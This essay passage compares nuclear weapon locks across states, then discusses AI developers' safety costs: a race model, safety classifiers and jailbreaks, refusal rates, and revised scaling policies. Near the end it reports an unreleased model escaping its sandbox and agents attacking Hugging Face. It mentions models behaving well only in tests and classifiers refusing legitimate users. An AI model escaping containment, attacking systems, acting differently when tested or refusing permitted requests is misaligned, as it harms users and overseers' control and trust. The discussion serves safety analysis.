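The documents he published in 2015 point to a different reason. Strategic Air Command wanted to save money by employing fewer launch officers. The remaining officers would have to work underground more often, so the command decided to let one member of each crew sleep during a shift. But its protection against unauthorized launch relied heavily on the rule that two officers watch each other. The command therefore needed the new panel to restrain the officer who was awake while the other slept.

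Blair adds that crews had been sleeping on duty all along and that the Air Force had ignored it. If so, the crews had not been reliably following the rule that was supposed to make a technical lock less necessary. Blair's campaign may have helped bring about a working code, but the plan to save on crews gave Strategic Air Command its own reason to want one.

Unlike an unchanging setting that every crew knows, a real code also has to be maintained. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Minot Airmen Update ICBM Launch Codes* reports that airmen have to visit each silo to change its codes. A visit can take up to 20 hours and requires extra guards. At that rate, changing the codes for the 50 missiles that Blair's crew could control would take up to 1,000 hours of work at the silos.

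### The safest bomb on an old aircraft

The dispute over the B61-5 bomb is better documented because Stevens took part in it. The B61-5, the first bomb with enhanced nuclear detonation safety (ENDS), reached production in late 1977. The Air Force planned to keep some of these bombs on quick reaction alert in Europe under F-4 fighter-bombers.

The F-4 was an old design, and the Air Force had not equipped it to send the bomb's unique signal after takeoff. The bomb's military requirements, set before the factory built the first bomb, therefore called for Sandia to add an external switch that could bypass one of the bomb's two main safety components.

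Under the proposed operating rules, the crew would set the switch to bypass when it loaded the bomb and leave it there for the whole alert period. Sandia objected in December 1977. Over the previous four years, F-4s had suffered at least five electrical faults of the kind the component guarded against, and one had operated a safety component in a bomb.

Stevens proposed that the ground crew give the bomb its signal when they entered the PAL code. Until then both safety components would stay in place. Designers normally want a safety switch to close as late as possible, ideally after the aircraft is committed to its target, but want a use-control lock to open soon after a valid order arrives, so that the weapon is ready. The F-4 could not send the signal in flight, so Stevens settled for the latest moment he thought practical on the ground.

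His plan would have protected the bomb while the aircraft stood on alert, which was most of the time, but not in flight. It would have given the ground crew an extra task just when the aircraft had to leave quickly, but the crew already had a code to enter, so the delay would probably have been short.

### The review that Stevens revived

New weapons could not enter service until the Defense Department had approved rules for handling them. The AEC, and later the Energy Department, took part in that approval. In the early 1960s the AEC often sent a small team to a base to watch the planned operations before it agreed to the rules. By 1968 these "field reviews" had almost stopped, but Stevens fought to keep the option in the regulations.

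He used it for the B61-5. Sandia now had to send its comments through a field office, which had already approved interim rules. Jack Howard, by then Sandia's executive vice president, sent a strongly worded protest. His draft warned that safety rules might end up without a civilian signature, which he called "unfortunate if not illegal". Stevens persuaded him to change "illegal" to "contrary to statutory intent".

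Stevens wanted Sandia's member of the review team to speak for its top management, so he chose his own director, Leon Smith. He later learned that Sandia counted only vice presidents and above as company officers.

The team visited an air base in West Germany and recommended approving the Air Force's rules. Smith told the Energy Department that he disagreed with the timing of the bypass. He thought the Air Force could meet its own takeoff deadline without bypassing the component at loading, and that it would be better to wait until the last opportunity before the aircraft left. Nobody took the disagreement higher. Stevens is certain that this was partly because the F-4 would soon lose its nuclear role. The bombs stood alert with the safeguard bypassed.

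### Orders from a distance, costs every day

In both cases, the people who wanted the safeguard did not have to work with it. A defense secretary or a laboratory could ask for it once, but the crews and their commanders had to meet a launch deadline every day, and any extra step could make them late. They also saw no immediate penalty for leaving the safeguard out, because a bypassed switch causes no trouble until the rare fault it would have stopped.

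Officials in Washington often did not know how the military was using its weapons. In the mid-1950s, before sealed-pit weapons arrived, Strategic Air Command began keeping bombers on ground alert with the nuclear capsules already inside the mechanism that could insert them in flight. This sacrificed part of the safety gained by storing the capsules separately. The AEC learned of the practice only when the warm capsules caused reliability problems, and Sandia then added sensing switches to the mechanism.

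Retrofits had a similar weakness. Military crews installed the kits that Sandia produced to add sensing switches to weapons in Europe. Some officers took the kits as an insult, especially after people began calling the switches "goofproofers". One of Sandia's senior managers was told bluntly that the Air Force had no "goof off" personnel.

In discussing the Goldsboro bombs, Stevens complained that nobody routinely checked whether units had installed a kit on time. The same was true of every retrofit, and he suspected in 2001 that this had not changed. He suggests somebody could have requested a special safety study instead of waiting for the next regular review. In their reviews of physical security, the safety groups checked only that protective measures existed and left the service that held the weapons to inspect whether they were adequate.

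### What got safeguards used

Sandia had more success when its engineers worked alongside the crews. The first PALs in Europe had trouble with their batteries and chargers, and many officers already resented the locks as something civilians had forced on them. Two Sandia engineers, Gene Ives and Ken Flynn, stayed in Europe to help the crews solve these problems and to send suggested design changes back to the laboratory. Stevens credits them with easing some of the resentment, though he still encountered it years later.

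Changing the equipment that crews already used also helped. The B61-5 bomb could provide much better protection than the F-4 allowed. When Peurifoy had the unique-signal equipment built into Strategic Air Command's new cockpit boxes, he removed the Air Force's best excuse for bypassing it on its bombers.

Civilian approval of the operating rules was useful but weak. It exposed the B61-5 dispute and made the Air Force show its procedures to an outside team. But the two sides never agreed whether the civilians had to consent or only be consulted, and the defense secretary could approve interim rules without their consent.

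Their position had also worsened in 1970, when Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, canceled the directive that gave the AEC its part in safety decisions. The departments took about 13 years to agree on a replacement, so Sandia raised its objection to the B61-5 rules without a presidential directive to support it.

A vote on the safety group did not guarantee influence over its decisions either. In the early 1980s the Army wanted crews of its Pershing II missile to rehearse countdowns to one second before launch, using real missiles with live warheads. The PAL would stay locked, but Stevens thought the practice absurd and drafted a statement against it. The group rejected his statement by five votes to two.

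After Goldsboro, the Air Force used a stronger method by keeping that type of bomb in storage until crews had altered it. Installing a kit normally took up a unit's working time, and the unit lost nothing if it didn't bother. But units could return these bombs to service only by installing the kit.

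## Why other nuclear states did or did not adopt locks

In the United States, civilian authority, accidents, pressure from engineers and military rivalry all influenced which safeguards nuclear weapons had. Other nuclear states faced the same always/never problem with less money, closer enemies and, in some cases, generals who had overthrown governments. An explanation that fits only the American record may depend too heavily on conditions particular to the United States.

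### Feaver's two conditions

Peter Feaver offered a general theory in *Command and Control in Emerging Nuclear Nations* (1992). He had little reliable information about the newer nuclear states, so he reasoned from the always/never problem. A government can choose assertive control, which makes weapons hard to use without its help, for example by locking them, keeping them in pieces or leaving them with a separate agency. Or it can choose delegative control, giving commanders working weapons and trusting them to wait for orders. Assertive control may leave the weapons unable to be used if an enemy kills the leaders, while delegative control may allow a commander to fire without permission.

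Feaver linked the choice to civil–military relations and time pressure. Leaders who trust their officers can delegate control of the weapons, while leaders who fear a coup will keep it to themselves. A state with a small arsenal, little territory and a nuclear-armed enemy nearby has reason to delegate, because it could lose its weapons before an order got through. The theory does not clearly predict what a country with both disloyal generals and a dangerous neighbor would do.

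The political scientist Vipin Narang raised a different objection in the Institute for Security and Technology's *When and Why Cede Nuclear Authority* (2019). Soldiers have to fire the weapons in the end, so every state gives them the ability to do so at some point, and what varies is when. Arceneaux (2021), in *Command and Control in Regional Nuclear Powers*, used timing to define three patterns:

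| Pattern | When commanders gain the ability to fire | Weapons in peacetime | Locks | Main danger | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assertive | Late in a crisis | In parts, far apart | Extensive | An enemy kills the leaders first | India |
| Conditional | Early in a crisis | In parts, close together | Crews can bypass them | A crisis escalates by mistake | Pakistan |
| Delegative | In peacetime | Assembled | Few or none | Accidental or unauthorized use | Britain |

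Arceneaux explains the patterns by whether a state has a stronger conventional enemy on its border, whether its regime faces threats at home and how independent its armed forces are. He reports that these factors correctly predict nine of ten cases. That is a little less impressive than it sounds, because he fitted three variables to ten cases whose arrangements scholars had already described. His interviews with retired Indian and Pakistani officials are probably more valuable.

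### Britain trusts its officers

The WE.177 was a British nuclear bomb in service from 1966 to 1998. Britain had 270 of them by 1977 (Walker, 2019, *A History of the United Kingdom's WE 177 Nuclear Weapons Programme*) and kept some in West Germany and aboard ships. In 2007 the BBC program *Newsnight* showed how a crew armed one. A crew member opened a panel with a coin, set the yield with an Allen key, then inserted and turned a small cylindrical key like one for a bicycle lock. Procedures called for two people, but nothing in the bomb enforced this, and arming it required no code.

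*Newsnight* also found that the defense ministry's chief scientific adviser, Solly Zuckerman, had recommended coded locks to the defense secretary in 1966. The Royal Navy objected that its officers "should be trusted", and no minister overruled it as Kennedy had overruled the Joint Chiefs. The Navy's recorded objection was about honor, not cost, even though Walker describes acute financial pressure on the bomb throughout the 1960s and the Treasury had tried to cancel the high-yield version in 1962.

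British submarine missiles have no coded locks. When *Newsnight* pointed this out, the Ministry of Defence said that a launch needs so many people acting together that such locks are "not relevant" on a submarine. The US Navy had once given much the same answer. AFP's *Britain defends nuclear safeguards after BBC report* (2007) contrasted this with the United States, Russia and France, where the forces need a code from the national leader.

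In *United Kingdom*, Gower (2019), a former submarine commander who later ran nuclear policy at the ministry, gives the policy of "last resort" as another reason for the absence of locks. Each new prime minister writes a letter telling the commander of every missile submarine what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. The commander may open it only after a long series of checks. Gower infers that each submarine sails with everything it needs to launch.

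This argument is stronger than the ministry's. A large crew may make a lock unnecessary, but a lock could defeat the policy behind the letters. The US Navy's later solution, which sends the crew the combination to a safe along with the launch order, would not work here because the letters are for when nobody is left to send an order. Britain could keep a code on board with the letter, but then the crew could open the lock without anyone ashore.

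Feaver's concept of time pressure combines two worries, responding too slowly and losing the people who give the orders. Only the second explains why British submarines have no locks. Speed has little to do with it, because British missiles have been at several days' notice to fire since the 1990s, and Britain has not aimed them at targets in peacetime since 1994.

Britain trusted its military to handle nuclear weapons years before officials thought a Soviet attack could destroy its bombers on the ground. In 1954, according to Arceneaux, the military chiefs told Bomber Command that it could mobilize its nuclear bombers before civilians authorized it. A review in the early 1960s confirmed that only the prime minister could authorize the use of nuclear weapons, but left the air force physically able to use them if the government had been destroyed.

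The Royal Air Force is due to return to the nuclear role with weapons that Britain cannot use without American approval. In June 2025 the government said it would buy 12 F-35A aircraft to carry American B61-12 bombs. According to *Resolution Tempered With Restraint* (Jinks, 2026), the bombs will stay in American custody until the US president releases them.

### The Soviet Union blocks launches from the center

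Much of what outsiders know about Soviet controls comes from Western intelligence and from interviews that Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman officer, conducted for *The Logic of Accidental Nuclear War* (1993). Both sources are less reliable than the American documents, so some details may be wrong.

The Soviet leadership first relied on separate custody. Western accounts say that the KGB, the security police, guarded the early warheads. A special directorate of the defense ministry later stored them apart from the units that would fire them. This resembled the AEC's custody of American capsules, but the Soviet leaders were guarding mainly against their own armed forces, where the Communist Party also placed political officers.

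Separate custody gave less protection once missiles were kept ready with warheads attached. Soviet engineers then added electronic blocking. According to Blair, a missile crew needed codes from the General Staff in Moscow to launch, and if it tried without them, higher headquarters would see the attempt and could block it. Soviet missile submarines also needed codes from outside the vessel, at a time when American submarines did not.

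Weapons sent abroad were harder to control. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the Soviet Union had dozens of short-range nuclear weapons on the island, apparently without coded locks. On October 27 Moscow cabled its commander there not to use any nuclear weapon without its permission, an order that would hardly have been necessary if locks had made such use impossible.

In the 1980s the Soviet Union added a system called Perimeter in case an attack killed or cut off its leaders. If the leaders had switched it on and then lost contact amid signs of a nuclear attack, a few officers in a protected bunker could order a launch. Moscow could therefore keep tight control over missile crews in peacetime and still retaliate if it was destroyed. Perimeter served roughly the same purpose as the British letters, but it put the decision in one bunker instead of on every submarine.

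The Soviet controls did not guard against an unauthorized launch by the top military command. During the attempted coup of August 1991, the plotters cut off President Gorbachev in Crimea and took the briefcase he would have used to authorize a strike. The General Staff held the codes that unblocked the missiles, and Blair concluded that it could have launched them without Gorbachev.

### India separates, Pakistan hedges

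India's politicians delegated very little control over nuclear weapons, even though they had little reason to expect a coup and Feaver's first condition predicts delegation in that case. Until at least the mid-2000s, the atomic energy department kept the nuclear cores, a defense research agency kept the other warhead parts, and the armed forces had only the missiles and aircraft, so none of them could assemble a weapon alone. Some analysts call this arrangement a "super-PAL" because it served the same purpose as a lock without any electronics.

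Admiral Arun Prakash, a former head of the Indian navy, told Arceneaux that civilians insisted on it because they feared that access to nuclear weapons would give the military too much power at home. Similar fears had long stopped them from appointing a single chief for all three services, a post the government announced only in 2019.

Indian officials have also said that their weapons have electronic locks, though the design is secret. A code seems to be necessary at the last stage before release. Before that, the prime minister's office has to approve four separate steps:

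1. arming the weapons;
2. dispersing them;
3. attaching them to missiles or aircraft;
4. handing them to the military.

Locks matter more as this separation disappears. India has been introducing missiles that come in sealed canisters with the warhead already attached, and it has missile submarines, which cannot return to port to collect warheads in a crisis. In 2024 the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) reported that India might be starting to keep some warheads on their launchers in peacetime. If so, India now relies on codes and procedures for some of the protection it used to get from storing warheads separately.

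In Pakistan, Feaver's two conditions point in opposite directions. The military has taken over the government four times, and India's conventional forces are much stronger. From 1998 to about 2019, India spent an average of $44.1 billion a year on its military and Pakistan $7.9 billion. Feroz Hassan Khan, a retired brigadier who worked on nuclear policy, thought Indian forces could break through in one to two weeks.

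Pakistan keeps its warhead parts separate in peacetime, but analysts think the parts are no more than about ten kilometers apart and may even be at the same site. Its locks take a 12-character code, according to Khalid Kidwai, who ran the army-led organization in charge of the arsenal until 2013. But Arceneaux concludes that technical teams at the bases can probably bypass the locks, and Khan has said that the units holding the weapons must be able to launch even if no order reaches them. This compromise should stop a thief or a rogue junior officer in peacetime, but it can be undone quickly in a crisis.

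Most of this information comes from retired Pakistani officers. They have reason to assure foreigners that nobody could steal a weapon and to assure India that the weapons would work, so it suits them to describe the locks as both strong and easy to bypass. The most detailed accounts are several years old. A constitutional amendment in November 2025 created a new commander for the nuclear forces, who must come from the army. If anything, this has tightened the generals' control.

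### China moves away from separate storage

For decades China kept most of its warheads away from its missiles and stored many of the warheads in a central complex in the mountains of Shaanxi province. The Communist Party's leader chairs the Central Military Commission, which controls their use. This assertive control suited a government that planned to absorb an attack and retaliate later.

Evidence about locks is scarcest for China. Western analysts generally assume that China has some kind of coded control, but no reliable public account describes how it works or who holds the codes.

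China is also changing how it handles its warheads. In 2024 SIPRI estimated that China might have placed about 24 warheads on missiles in peacetime for the first time. The Pentagon reported in 2025 that China had probably loaded more than 100 missiles into new silos, although those missiles do not necessarily carry warheads. In 2023 the Party's leaders showed that they distrusted the officers in charge of the land-based missiles by removing both the commander and the political commissar of the Rocket Force. If distrust leads to locks, China should be fitting strict ones now, but outsiders cannot check whether it is.

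### Should a state help its rivals build locks?

A government may want locks but not know how to build them. That is unlikely to explain why Britain went without them, because a 1958 agreement lets the British and American governments exchange information about weapon design.

Kennedy's officials wanted the Soviet Union to have locks too, since an unauthorized Soviet missile would probably have landed on the United States or its allies. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, explained the idea of the locks in a public speech in Michigan without revealing the circuits, partly so that Soviet officials would hear about them. A 1971 agreement committed both countries to maintain and improve their own protections against accidental and unauthorized use, but left each to decide what it needed. After the Soviet collapse the United States gave Russia armored blankets for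 warheads and more secure railcars, which neither country had to disclose a design to give or receive.

Locks themselves are harder to share because they connect to the firing system. An engineer who helps fit one may learn how the other country's warhead works or reveal something about American designs. According to David Sanger and William Broad of the *New York Times*, the Clinton administration turned down a Chinese request for lock technology in the 1990s because it feared giving away too much.

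Later cooperation with China did not extend to the warheads themselves. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes Stanford University's exchanges with Chinese nuclear experts from 2014 to 2020, which dealt largely with nuclear terrorism. Even this kind of contact is now mostly unofficial. The U.S. and Chinese governments opened a nuclear security center near Beijing in 2016, but their rivalry has since derailed official work, according to NTI (2026), which helped bring experts from both countries together there in July 2026.

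Sharing locks with Pakistan also raised a legal problem. Sanger and Broad reported in 2007 that the United States had secretly spent almost $100 million to help Pakistan protect its arsenal, with equipment such as helicopters and night-vision goggles, but had decided that the law did not allow it to share locks. American law restricts the release of weapon designs. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also forbids helping any state outside the five it recognizes as nuclear powers to make or acquire nuclear weapons, though it is debatable whether a lock counts as such help. Pakistani officials objected that American hardware might contain a hidden switch to disable their bombs, and Pakistan built its own locks.

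Feaver and his fellow political scientist Emerson Niou pointed out in 1996 that helping new nuclear states manage their weapons can undercut the effort to stop states from building them. A government that expects such help has less to fear from building a weapon.

Another worry is that a safer weapon is easier to deploy. Arceneaux explains that a lock separates control over a weapon from possession of it, so leaders can give a weapon to a distant unit and still decide when it can be used. In NATO, Kennedy's locks made it easier to justify sending more warheads to allied forces.

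The total risk can rise even if the lock works well. Suppose a country assembles its weapons for only ten days a year, and a lock would cut the daily risk of unauthorized use to a tenth. If the lock persuades the country to keep the weapons assembled for 300 days, it has 30 times as many days of exposure at a tenth of the daily risk, so the annual risk triples. (These numbers are invented. With fewer than 100 days, the lock would still reduce the risk.)

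The recent cases suggest that locks permit deployment more often than they cause it. Kidwai explained in 2015 that Pakistan developed its short-range Nasr missile because Indian officers were discussing a quick, limited invasion. India wanted submarines because they are hard to destroy. Both countries would probably have gone ahead with poor locks or none. The worry that locks encourage deployment is therefore most serious when a state still keeps its weapons in pieces and has not decided to assemble them.

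RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) cites the help with Soviet locks as a precedent for making a competitor safer. It also warns that technical help could improve Chinese AI, and suggests that sharing procedures for managing risk or reporting incidents may be safer.

### Fear of officers compared with accidents and rivalry

How much leaders feared their own officers predicts control over nuclear weapons better than accidents, rivalry, or the actual danger those officers posed. The armed forces obeyed civilians in both India and Britain, but Indian politicians distrusted theirs and kept the warheads from them, while British ministers accepted the Navy's assurances. Feaver's condition depends on how stable civil-military relations are, so it wrongly predicts looser control in India.

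The French case partly supports the explanation. In April 1961 rebel French generals seized Algiers while a nuclear device was in the Algerian desert for a test. The government detonated it a few days later, and some historians think it hurried to keep the device from the rebels. Since 1964 a special police unit has watched over French nuclear weapons for the government. But Arceneaux says that France later gave its First Army the ability to use short-range nuclear weapons, because it wanted the Soviet Union to believe that even a limited attack could lead to nuclear war.

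Explaining tight control by leaders' fear can easily become circular if the control is also the evidence for the fear. Arceneaux partly avoids this by using non-nuclear evidence, such as who chooses senior commanders, to judge how independent the armed forces are. Prakash's testimony is better evidence because he described the fear directly. But there are only nine nuclear states, and most keep the relevant documents secret.

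Accidents are a poor explanation for why states did or did not adopt locks, partly because locks are not meant to prevent accidents. Pakistan tightened its controls mainly because an insider, the scientist A. Q. Khan, had sold nuclear technology abroad. It set up a new security division and began screening everyone in the program every two years.

Rivalry does not predict whether a state will adopt locks. The United States and the Soviet Union were each other's main enemy and both adopted them, while Britain also faced the Soviet threat and did not. Rivalry does help explain why some states leave their forces able to bypass locks or operate without them. Pakistan lets its units bypass the lock because it fears an Indian invasion, and Britain leaves locks off its submarines because a Soviet or Russian attack might destroy London.

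Fear of officers is also a weaker predictor of who will hold the codes. The army controls them in Pakistan, and the General Staff controlled them in the Soviet Union. The locks restrained junior officers in both countries but did little to protect politicians from the generals most able to overthrow them.

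## What AI developers give up for safety under competition

Rivalry poorly predicted which nuclear states adopted locks, but AI companies give it as a main reason for not slowing down alone. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical version of this argument, using a small model of teams competing to develop the first powerful AI. In the model, teams that all want to avoid a disaster can still end up risking one.

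### A race in which caution costs speed

Each team's capability, c, is a random number between 0 and a maximum, µ, with every value equally likely. The team then chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

When µ is large, skill decides most races, so a team gains little by skipping precautions. The other important number is enmity, e. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. When e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and when e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

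In a simple example, two teams compete with µ and e both equal to 1, and neither knows how capable it or its rival is. If both choose complete safety, each has a 0.5 chance of winning and an expected payoff of 0.5. If one team cuts its safety to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to about 0.595 and its expected payoff to 0.595 × 0.9, or about 0.54. The other team has the same reason to cut. They settle at a safety of 0.5, where the added danger from a further cut cancels the better chance of winning. The chance of a disaster is then 0.5, and each team's expected payoff is 0.25. Both teams would do better if they returned to complete safety together, but a team that returned alone would expect less than 0.25.

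With n teams, the general answer in this version is s = µ/(en), or complete safety if that fraction is 1 or more. The paper has similar formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With µ at 1, they give these chances of a disaster:

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
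| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams make a disaster more likely here because each one has a smaller chance of winning, and so worries less about the safety of a system it probably won't build. But if skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, extra teams reduce the risk, because a weak team that takes risks is then unlikely to win. Lower enmity between teams reduces the risk in either case.

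Surprisingly, knowing more about capabilities can make teams less safe. A team that knows it is weak has good reason to take risks, and a team that sees a rival close behind has to cut precautions to stay ahead. When all teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity. At an enmity of 1, a lead of 0.3 over the second team allows the leader a safety level of only 0.3.

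The model leaves out most of what decided the weapons cases. It has no president who can order every team to take precautions, no engineer who can make precautions less burdensome, and no customer who prefers a safe system. The race has only one winner. Each team also knows exactly how dangerous its own system is, whereas the weapons laboratories repeatedly fielded warheads that they wrongly believed were one-point safe. Armstrong and colleagues suggest some refinements, such as unequal enmity and a race that unfolds gradually. The model explains how competition could reduce precautions that every competitor wants, but its percentages are not forecasts.

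### Computing time and refused requests

In the race model, the alignment tax (whatever a developer gives up for safety) is always lost speed. Real developers give up several things, and computing time is the easiest to measure. Anthropic runs classifiers alongside its Claude models. These separate programs monitor a conversation and block it if the user seems to be getting help with, for example, a biological weapon. The classifiers have to withstand jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions.

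*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that an improved version of the first system added 23.7 percent to the computing used to run the model, even with classifiers built from a smaller Claude model to reduce the increase. In a random sample of 5,000 conversations from Claude's ordinary users, the system raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations.

Some of those 19 users may have wanted something dangerous. For the others, the refusal was equivalent to a dud, because the system failed a legitimate user. A rate of 19 in 5,000 is well below the one dud in 100 that the American military accepted in its nuclear weapons, but a chatbot's customers can easily switch to a competitor.

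A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) compared that design with three newer ones. The best of them works in two stages. The first is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to internal signals the model already produces while answering, so it takes very little extra computation. Only exchanges that look suspicious go on to the second stage, which combines the probe with a full classifier. If a full check adds 24 percent to the computation for an exchange and one exchange in 20 needs it (the second number is invented), the average increase is about 1.2 percent.

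The two-stage system needed about a fortieth of the computing of a single classifier that reads every exchange in full, and it refused 0.05 percent of real traffic. That isn't strictly comparable with the earlier 0.38 percent, which measured an increase in refusals on a sample. Attackers also found fewer serious weaknesses per thousand attempts, so protection improved while the overhead fell. Anthropic sells the models that these classifiers protect and has an interest in showing that the overhead is small. Still, the combined result is plausible, and it resembles the history of ENDS, which gave bombs better electrical safety without the nuclear tests that a new explosive required.

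Neither paper's figures include the staff time. The Anthropic employee who led the 2026 revision of the company's safety policy describes some of this work in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Engineers had to build the classifiers into the company's products and keep updating both. Other staff dealt with complaints about blocked requests, decided which customers deserved exemptions, and made sure partner companies ran the same checks. Sandia's engineers had given similar attention to coded locks in Europe. The employee thinks Anthropic would not have achieved this level of protection without a written policy, but remains "pretty uncertain" that it was worth the effort.

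### Lost skills, restricted tests and late releases

A developer can also give up some of a model's ability. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer removes material about cyberattacks from the training data, and the model's score on a hacking test falls from 90 to 80 percent. Its failure rate doubles. But if the developer's previous model scored only 35 percent, the restricted model is still much better at hacking than the one it replaces. The loss of ability falls partly on people who defend computer systems, because they need much of the same knowledge as attackers.

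This kind of safeguard suits a developer that publishes its model's weights, the numbers a user needs to run a private copy. Anyone with a copy can leave out a separate classifier, but restoring knowledge the model lacks is harder. The safeguard resembles insensitive high explosive, which remains until somebody rebuilds the warhead, although retraining a model is far easier.

One safeguard can also take effort away from another. Anthropic worked hard to limit how fast data can leave its systems, which makes it harder to steal something as large as a model's weights. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the employee who led the revision calls this effort reasonable, but worries that focusing on a few such measures led the company to neglect many small security improvements. Some of Sandia's managers had similarly objected that rebuilding old bombs would take money from other research.

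Safer testing can make research less convenient. A developer could cut off its agents' internet access during tests so that they cannot damage real websites. But agents built to browse the web for customers are harder to test without it, and an artificial substitute may contain more clues that the model is in a test. This restriction would resemble the order that took nuclear weapons off airborne alert after the Thule crash, because managers could impose it at once, without redesigning anything, and lift it just as quickly.

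Delaying a release may be the largest sacrifice, and outsiders find it hard to measure. A company that holds back a finished model loses sales, but it can still use the model for its own research and may gain on its rivals. By contrast, the bombs that the Air Force kept in bunkers after the Goldsboro accident were no use to anyone. Withholding a badly controlled model only partly protects the people it puts at risk, because the company may still be using it internally.

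A company can also delay developing new models, as OpenAI did in August 2026. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported on August 18 that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources into safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published the same day, gives two reasons for concern: the July attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might cross the company's highest threshold for cyberattack ability.

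GPT-6 Astra was on sale by September 11. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that heavy use led OpenAI to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan for a time. OpenAI later said that a pause in September had come "at a real competitive cost". The pause may well have hurt OpenAI competitively, since weeks matter in a field that moves this fast, but the company was short of computing power and probably had not lost many customers. The closest weapons case is the depth limit that the Navy placed on its submarines after the loss of Thresher. That limit also reduced performance until better safeguards were ready.

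### Whether customers pay for safety

Some people in the industry think the benefits of safety can make up for what a company gives up to provide it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes the fullest case in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he describes a "Race to the Top" in which good practices spread because they attract people. When recruits join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that those companies then become much more interested in the practice "almost without fail". He says customers and the press sometimes have the same effect.

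The best early evidence that alignment can improve a product came from OpenAI. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang and colleagues used human ratings of a language model's answers to train it to follow instructions. Raters preferred the answers of a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had more than 100 times as many parameters. This kind of alignment had a negative alignment tax, because customers would pay more for a model that followed instructions and OpenAI could run a smaller one.

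Customers' preference for safe products could reduce the risk even if it made up for only part of the speed that teams lose by taking precautions. Suppose it made up for half of that loss for each team in the race model (this is an added illustration, not a result from the paper). When nobody knows any team's capability, the two teams at an enmity of 1 would then choose complete safety, because cutting corners would gain them only half as much. With five teams, the chance of a disaster would fall from 80 to 60 percent.

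Anthropic's success fits Amodei's view. In a critical essay, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) noted that the company had made a profit for two quarters in a row and was beating OpenAI. But the race model predicts that a company in the lead can take more precautions, so Anthropic's success may explain some of its safety. Amodei is also a chief executive describing his own recruiting pitch. He writes, too, that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or "substantial chunks" of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. If so, safety does not always help a company commercially, at least in the short run.

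This view is limited mainly because customers pay for what they can see and what affects them. A business notices when an agent deletes the wrong files, but it can't easily tell if a model behaves well only when its input looks like a test. It also gains almost nothing from a classifier that stops a stranger from making a biological weapon, and that classifier may even block the business's own harmless requests. The Navy likewise paid for less sensitive explosive in its ordinary bombs because its own sailors lived close to them.

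### Promises that depend on rivals

Where safeguards cost more than they earn, developers have begun to make their promises depend on what competitors do. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, its policy on which safeguards dangerous models need. The company wrote that it "may adjust" its requirements if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risks had really changed, to announce the adjustment, to check that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective".

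Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism. The condition about overall risk is a fairly weak check. Once a rival sells a system that can help with an attack, a second such system may add only a little danger, so a company could relax its safeguards and still meet the condition. The requirement to announce the change is probably a stronger check, because it would give customers, employees and officials a chance to object.

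Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped its commitment to bring the risk from its own models down to an acceptable level whatever other companies did. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, separates what the company will do in any case from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says of the industry measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The policy argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful one would lose its chance to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in PC Gamer).

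Anthropic has kept its existing safeguards and still promises classifiers for chemical and biological weapons that are at least as robust as its first ones. For more capable AI that can do the work of a whole research staff, it recommends that the industry protect its models against even well-resourced state attackers. In its own plan, Anthropic promises ambitious research projects on security, thorough logs of its internal AI development and reviews by outsiders, but not that level of protection.

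*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the research organization GovAI, confirms that Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause but did not lower any existing safeguard. It also points out a clause that could strengthen safeguards. If a competitor has a more effective safeguard, Anthropic will match it if the cost is similar.

The employee who led the revision defends it on more practical grounds. Anthropic's leaders thought their models might well reach the next thresholds within two years, and the old policy seemed to require security that the company could not build in that time without pausing, perhaps for years. Staff felt that this distorted their assessments of risk, which is plausible, since one finding would stop the company's main business. The employee also doubts that a lone pause would persuade anyone else. In May 2025 Anthropic had added protections because it could no longer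 show that the risk from biological weapons was low, and nine months later it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A company that paused because of such inconclusive evidence might seem to be raising a false alarm.

These arguments are serious, but almost any developer could use them as an excuse at almost any time, because nearly every developer has a less careful competitor. Anthropic also changed its promise early. Its policy says that the situation it fears, in which a careful developer pauses and others overtake it, "has not yet arisen". The Pentagon likewise replaced its 1 percent rule for cluster munitions before the deadline, because of wars it might have to fight.

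A company's written policies are an imperfect guide to what it does. OpenAI's policy reserved the right to relax its safeguards, but the company later paused on its own after its agents attacked another company and a model escaped. Those events evidently influenced the decision more than the policy did.

### Limits that rivals would share
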